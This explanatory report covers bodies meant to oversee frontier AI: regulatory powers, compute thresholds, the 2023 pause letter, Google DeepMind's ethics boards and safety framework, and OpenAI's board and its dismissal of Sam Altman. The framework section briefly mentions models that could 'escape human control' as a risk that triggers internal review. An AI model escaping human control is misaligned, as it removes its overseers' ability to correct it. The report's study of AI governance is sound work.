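# Who was meant to supervise or slow frontier AI development, and what became of those institutions

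## What it means to supervise frontier AI, and which powers count

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2014 those companies and several governments have set up or promised bodies to supervise the work: ethics boards, a nonprofit board, a benefit trust, government testing institutes, state regulators and an office of the European Union. Supervising may mean only offering an opinion that the company is free to ignore, or it may mean holding blocking power, the authority to delay or forbid the training or release of a model.

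### From plan to release

A developer first decides how large to make a model, what data to use, and how many chips to run for how long. The next stage is pre-training, a computation that adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) step by step to fit a vast body of data. It takes months and a large part of the company's computing power. The developer then trains the model in shorter rounds, using chosen examples (fine-tuning) and rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning), and tests it for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. The company's own staff usually get the model next, and the public gets it last, if at all.

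An outsider could step in at any of these points. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, set out how a government might do it. Before training, the company would notify the government, and later on would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators already prepare. A regulator who found the case unconvincing could refuse permission. During training, officials could check how well the company guards the model's weights (the file of finished parameters, which is enough to copy the model), and auditors could compare the usage reports of large data centres with the runs that companies had declared. Before release, independent experts would test the model, and the regulator would then authorise it or require more work.

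A check that applies only at public release misses the weeks or months in which only the company uses the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Staff may also use versions that lack the usual refusals and can access the company's own code and servers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the gap to product law, where duties begin when a product reaches the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, do cover internal use. They require developers to explain how they manage its risks and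 to report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but neither law makes the company wait for a response.

The practical argument for waiting until late is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a regulator who must decide beforehand has to rely on a forecast. Belfield accepts this but concludes that somebody has to look earlier, using whatever rough indicator is available, because a model may be dangerous as soon as it is finished.

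### Six powers

The powers that an oversight body can hold run roughly from weak to strong, and other industries have examples of each.

1. To receive information. Drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note.
2. To test or inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data.
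3. To publish findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, determines the probable cause of a crash and issues safety recommendations, which it cannot enforce.
4. To impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration imposes civil penalties for breaches of aviation rules, and the NTSB hears appeals.
5. To block. The FDA can order a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* define as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend a running one.
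6. To remove leaders. US federal banking regulators can remove a bank's director or officer for serious misconduct.

A body can hold a strong power but lack the weaker ones it needs to use it. The FDA can stop a clinical trial in time because the company must first describe the trial to the agency. A regulator that could forbid an AI release but had no right to see test results would have to rely on the company's word or on press reports.

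The value of testing can also depend on who sets the terms. Nuclear inspectors do not negotiate with the plant over whether they can enter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers of frontier models, by contrast, usually get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

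Supervisory bodies should not necessarily have all six powers. When a regulator wrongly blocks a useful product, people lose its benefits, and a regulator whom the public blames for accidents but not for delays will tend to block too often. Lawmakers who know little about a technology may reasonably start with the power to gather information. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as structured transparency that builds evidence for later rules without freezing the industry.

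### Where the authority comes from

The value of a supervisory power depends on its source. A statute binds a company whether or not the company agrees. Only the legislature can repeal it and only a court can strike it down, although in the United States Congress can also override a state law (preemption). Statutory power is the most durable kind, but a legislature can still weaken it by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces the law.

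A US president can issue an executive order without Congress, using powers granted by the Constitution or an earlier statute, and any later president can revoke it the same way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of very large models to notify the government, describe how they protected the models' weights and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

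A company's charter can give power to a board, a committee or a trust, but the people who can change the charter are mostly inside the company. In a Delaware stock corporation, the directors propose an amendment and the shareholders vote on it, unless the charter gives someone else a veto. The same rule applies to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In many nonprofits, the directors can amend the charter themselves, subject to the state attorney general's supervision of charitable assets.

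A promise is the weakest basis for supervision, since the company that made it can withdraw it and risk only its reputation. At the Seoul summit of 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The British government's institute also relies on voluntary cooperation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it evaluates models by agreement with developers, without a statutory mandate.

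Some arrangements mix these types. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to write and follow a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The state can enforce the framework, but the company writes it, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for its contents. A developer with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vague one.

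We can assess any oversight body by asking what its legal basis was, what it could order, who could overrule or abolish it, and what happened when somebody tested its power. The last question is hard to answer from the record of orders alone, because a body that has never issued an order may be weak, or may be so credible that companies comply in advance. It helps to know whether a company ever changed a plan it had wanted to carry out.

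### Compute thresholds

Any law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The two thresholds in use are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, it would take about 53,000 chips to reach the lower threshold in a week, and ten times as many to reach the higher one.

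The lower threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". It is therefore classed as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company may therefore have to give notice while the model is still in training.

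The higher figure, 10^26, comes from the United States, where Biden's order used it for reporting duties. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had advised against counting the later training because it usually came to about 1% of the total. Developers have since begun to put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so SB 53's broader count now looks like the safer choice.

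The gap between the two figures is wide in practice. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 published models at or above 10^25, including GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. (The order also covered training in progress, so a developer may have owed a report sooner.) Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Unless someone raises it, a threshold that once covered only frontier models will soon cover many others.

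Heim and Koessler defend the measure by arguing that a company can estimate compute before training starts, that a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing any secrets, and that small firms fall below the threshold automatically. They want the regulator to use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and to decide what safeguards to require based on the examination.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that works this way. The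 ratio is illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that compute at the time of use can replace some training compute, and none of the threshold rules the paper reviews attaches any duty to it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report.

A threshold's effect depends on the rule attached to it. In the laws above, crossing one brings duties to report, test and take precautions, but it could equally trigger a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would outlaw training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations. The lowest limit is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

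### What people expected in 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main companies. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system, and liability for harm. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field,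 and Elon Musk.

The signatories could quote OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The signatories said that point had come. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that he favoured a licensing agency. For a few months it was reasonable to expect that some government would soon have the power to block the development of a frontier system.

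Other governments were already leaning against a pause. On the day news of the letter broke, Britain published a plan that would "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The letter also didn't explain how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" or how to verify a halt, so even a willing government would first have had to work out both.

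The six-month pause did not happen, and no government imposed a moratorium. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took more than twice GPT-4's training compute. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after the letter, and its Grok-3 took about 22 times GPT-4's training compute.

Governments acted on some of the letter's longer list. Biden's order required reporting, Britain set up a testing institute, and the EU passed its Act in 2024. That September, Belfield wrote that frontier AI regulation was government policy in the United States, China, the EU and Britain, and treated prior approval of training runs as a plausible later step. The Future of Life Institute went further in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely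 and strong public support. The institute's site lists 134,015 signatures.

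## Ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and other large technology companies

### The board that DeepMind's founders asked for

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. According to press reports at the time, the founders agreed to sell only if Google created an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at about $500 million. Its writer admitted having no idea what such a board would do.

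Outsiders learned little about what DeepMind's ethics board did. Google didn't mention the board when it announced the purchase of DeepMind, and the public learned of it through a leak to the news site The Information. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign of the company's leadership on ethics. But three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had ever formally met. Journalists have since described one meeting, which Elon Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. Their accounts rely largely on participants' memories, and Google has not published minutes or a charter.

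The board's powers are just as unclear. If the founders did write the board into the sale contract, they could perhaps have enforced it in court, but by then they worked for the buyer. In 2017 Suleyman said that the board concentrated on AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as a problem 10 to 30 years away. That focus left out DeepMind's existing dispute over patient data from England's National Health Service. New Scientist had revealed in 2016 that the company had access to the data, and Quartz called that access "legally inappropriate".

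DeepMind set up a more open body for its health work. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) named its nine members in its annual report, among them Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. The panel could examine the health projects and publish its findings, but it had no power to stop them. It ended because of a reorganisation, after Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the health team the panel supervised.

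In October 2017 DeepMind also launched a research unit called Ethics & Society. Its job was to study the effects of new technologies on society, according to *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017). DeepMind did not announce that the unit would have any authority over the laboratory's own projects.

### The bid for a separate legal structure

DeepMind's leaders meanwhile wanted something stronger than a board. They asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they believed that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The talks had gone on for two years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* reported in May 2021 that Google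 had ended them.

A separate structure could have mattered much more than the ethics board. If a nonprofit had owned the research, its directors would have had a legal duty to a stated purpose, and Alphabet might have needed their consent to use the results. Alphabet had little reason to accept those limits, because it had bought the company, had since invested billions of dollars in AI, and regarded the technology as central to its future. DeepMind had earned nothing in its early years and depended on Alphabet for money and computing power, so its founders had no way to insist on independence.

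In April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed Google's management, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The merger gave him influence over Google's most important AI products but ended any realistic prospect of a separate DeepMind.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to the California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep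 separate leadership and research autonomy. The change also had an obvious commercial motive, since Gemini had fallen behind its rivals, especially at writing code.

### Google's advisory council of 2019

Google also tried an outside council for the whole company, announcing the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on hard questions under Google's 2018 AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could not block a product, and Google did not have to take its advice.

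Google's external AI ethics council never gave any advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company and had worked with the military. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment and promising to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

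There was a reasonable case for the appointments. Google's products affect people of every political view, and a council made up only of people its employees liked would have had little credibility with everyone else. The employees replied that someone who opposed legal protections for a group should not advise on whether a system treated that group fairly. Google had picked all eight members itself and published no selection procedure, so it could not cite one when people attacked its choices. An advisory council offers a company little besides credibility, and once this one had lost that, Google could close it and lose almost nothing.

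### Who can block a Gemini release

By then DeepMind had an internal review committee, which considered, for example, how to release AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. After the merger, a Responsibility and Safety Council chaired by two DeepMind executives took over that work, while Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council. Google employees ran all of these bodies.

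According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), the clearest source on releases, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while other forums and expert reviews handle the many applications built on the models. An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities. Google's description of these forums mentions neither of the two older councils.

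A forum that approves releases can presumably also block them. Google does not name its members there or explain what happens if they disagree with Pichai. Their authority comes from Google's management, which can overrule or abolish the forum and which answers to Alphabet's board. The board answers to the shareholders, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

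The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains the rules that reviewers apply to the most serious risks.

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test whether the model has reached a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm if nobody took precautions. One such level is real help with a high-impact cyberattack. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for some risks.
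2. If the model has reached a level, staff develop safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. For a critical level they must also write a safety case.
3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only then may an outside release go ahead. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, the same rule covers high-risk use inside Google.

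The rule that Step 3 replaced, from the February 2025 version, required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before general availability (Google DeepMind, 2025). Step 3 also applies to more limited outside releases, although the governance function can waive the capability test for low-risk ones, such as access for a few trusted testers.

The 2025 text gave examples of the bodies that might decide, including the two DeepMind councils. The governance section of the 2026 text is a single paragraph that describes a "well-established and comprehensive" structure without naming any body or person. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but calls this section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Under SB 53, a release without any approval could expose Google to a penalty,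 but Google chooses who approves.

Reviewers also have wide discretion over what counts as acceptable. They may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case the added risk from Google's release "is likely low". This reasoning is sound for a single release, since someone who wants to misuse a model will use whichever is easiest, but it is more troubling across the industry because one careless developer can lower the standard for every company that reasons this way. Google DeepMind writes that some precautions do much less good unless all the relevant companies adopt them.

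In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it designed and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke commitments Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In August 2025, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating the summit commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had labelled the March version experimental and published a card some weeks later. It said that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks. That may well be true. The missing card was a failure to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone had reviewed the model beforehand.

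Google did better with the next generation. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report on how the model compared with the framework's thresholds and why it considered the model safe to release. It had also given Britain's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now has cards for more than twenty Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated 13 October 2026.

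The best-documented delay of a Gemini model seems to have had little to do with safety review. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by early August. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's neglect of coding ability, while Google said only that the model was in testing. The company has not publicly described any release that the Launch Review forum refused, so outsiders cannot tell how the forum decides when safety conflicts with a launch date.

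### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

The AI principles that guide these reviews are voluntary. Google adopted them in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. They included a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

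The practical effect became clearer in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. When Anthropic declined to drop its own restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

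Some of DeepMind's London staff launched a union drive in May 2026, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Even if the staff win recognition through the statutory procedure, Google would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Military contracts would remain a matter for management unless Google agreed otherwise.

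### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft reassigned most of them in October 2022 and eliminated the remaining team of about seven in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, the newsletter Platformer reported that month. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the internal rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and across its product teams. A year later, Microsoft counted more than 400 people doing this work, over half of them full-time.

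Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. According to The Information, most of the members moved to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its core products and that they would keep working on responsible AI across the company. There was no mass dismissal, but the breakup left Meta without a central group whose main job was to look for problems in other teams' products.

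xAI's change was of another kind. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped this status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The status had given no outsider the power to stop a model, and in general only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to the public purpose. The loss was therefore small in practice, though it removed one legal argument that a dissenting shareholder might have used.

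All three companies have since published safety frameworks, which are among the twelve that the research organisation METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks deal with dangerous capabilities, which the disbanded teams mostly did not cover, and are better seen as adding to those teams' work than as replacing it. A framework can commit a company to a procedure, but somebody still has to notice unexpected problems and be free to object.

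### Safety staff inside product teams

The companies have a serious argument for spreading safety staff through product teams. People who work beside the engineers see a design early, when it is still easy to change, and understand it well enough to propose an alternative. A separate board meets occasionally, depends on what managers choose to show it, and often sees a product only after the launch date is set. Embedded staff can also test products on a scale that a board meeting four times a year could not. Google, which describes its responsibility work as "fully embedded" in research and product development, reports that one of its teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its AI systems misbehave.

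This arrangement is weak because these employees usually report to managers whose success depends on shipping the product. Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics team warned in a memo that an image generator could harm artists' livelihoods and suggested remedies. Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without adopting them. A separate board might not have done better, since this team was itself fairly separate and the company still ignored it. OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its preparedness team has prompted the same argument about where to place safety staff within a company.

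Very little evidence compares the two designs directly. No company has published how often embedded staff or a central board delayed a product, what they asked for, and whether they got it. DeepMind's secret board and Google's short-lived council are discouraging examples of separate bodies, but neither had a known veto, so they are weak evidence about a board with one. The health panel is a somewhat better example because it had named members and published its findings, but it too depended on a company that could abolish it by reorganising. A company can also use both designs. Airlines employ their own safety staff and still answer to a regulator, and Google has internal reviewers and has also signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditors.

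Alex Turner's experience at DeepMind suggests that employees have limited influence once a decision is mainly commercial or political. He had worked on its AI safety team for more than two years and spent months arguing internally over Google's military work, and he tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as an ally. According to Nolan, the effort failed. Turner resigned in June 2026 and gave the Pentagon deal as the trigger.

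## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had far more power than any of the bodies at Google. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, it could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote on its members. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

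### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance anyone's private gain, according to the articles of incorporation that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes. (The letter was part of a later campaign to keep the nonprofit in control.) Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. By late 2023 control worked like this:

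1. The nonprofit had a board of six directors, who chose their own successors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote them out.
2. The nonprofit owned a management company, which in turn controlled the for-profit business. Investors and employees had financial stakes in the business but no say in who ran it.
3. Under the business's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain also quotes, the mission and OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".
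4. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that went to the nonprofit. *Non-profit motives*, a news article from November 2023, reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that doubles it in about four years.
5. The board decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI. This mattered to Microsoft, the largest investor, because its licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology.

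Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and its total passed $13 billion by 2024, but it got no seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap on investors' returns removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But a hundredfold return on Microsoft's first $1 billion would be $100 billion, so the cap left plenty of incentive to take risks.

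Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the interview in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after the board had tried to fire him.

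OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was close and careful enough, and no rival could have enforced the promise. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever invoked it. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the commitment from the new principles it published in April 2026.

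### The joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review individual models, which the nonprofit's directors did not do. Microsoft described the committee in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023. The companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. When a model reached one, the committee had to review it before its first release or a later deployment. Staff prepared documents for the committee on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by attacking the model themselves. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft did not explain what would happen if one of the companies went ahead without approval.

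In 2022 Microsoft seems to have tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the committee had evaluated the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. McCauley heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

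It is unclear what Altman knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leaders did not learn of the test when it happened. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board. Both could be true if he found out between the test and the meeting. The summary also makes a more direct charge: in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

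Nobody has shown that the Indian test hurt anyone. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, said in court in 2026 that the model posed no huge risk. She objected because the company needed reliable procedures in place before its models became more powerful. The episode also showed a weakness in the committee, which depended on the cooperation of the two companies it was meant to restrain.

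### Five days in November

Four directors, Sutskever and the three outsiders, voted on 16 November to remove Altman, and told him the next day, a Friday. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did and, as Confino (2023) reported, had no legal means of reversing it.

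Investors began pressing for Altman's return over the weekend. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, but the companies did not merge. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

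Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them could have jobs there. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

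The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but did not immediately rejoin the board, and he agreed to an investigation into the events. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

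Altman has claimed that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought it. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI #16* that The New Yorker's reporting differs from this account. McCauley later testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

In December 2023 OpenAI published a safety framework that let the board reverse executives' decisions about whether a model was safe to release, as The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported. On paper, this gave the new directors a more specific power than the old ones had. OpenAI later made a committee of directors responsible for overseeing safety decisions.

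### What the directors knew

The public learned the details slowly, partly because OpenAI's contracts required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave up his equity instead of signing. After these terms became public in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, according to Fortune (2024).

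In an interview about the dismissal that month, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. He had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund whose profits OpenAI's investors would not share. Altman maintained that he had not benefited from it.

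The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It said the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also said the old directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

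OpenAI published only this summary. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned digest of The New Yorker's investigation, reports that WilmerHale wrote no report and orally briefed only Summers and Taylor. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. If there was no written report, the other directors and the attorneys general who supervise charities had no document to check the conclusion against.

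The New Yorker also described memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The memos recorded "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever had given his account to the outside directors before the vote. According to Fortune (2026), he confirmed in court that he had accused Altman in it of a "consistent pattern of lying".

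### Musk's lawsuit

That testimony came from a case brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He first sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission and enriching themselves. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and the removal of both men, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also asked the court to undo the October 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

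The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and several witnesses testified about the board's dealings with Altman. McCauley explained that his honesty mattered so much because the directors had to oversee the for-profit company and relied mainly on what he told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying they had no "high degree of confidence at all" in that information. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year before the vote.

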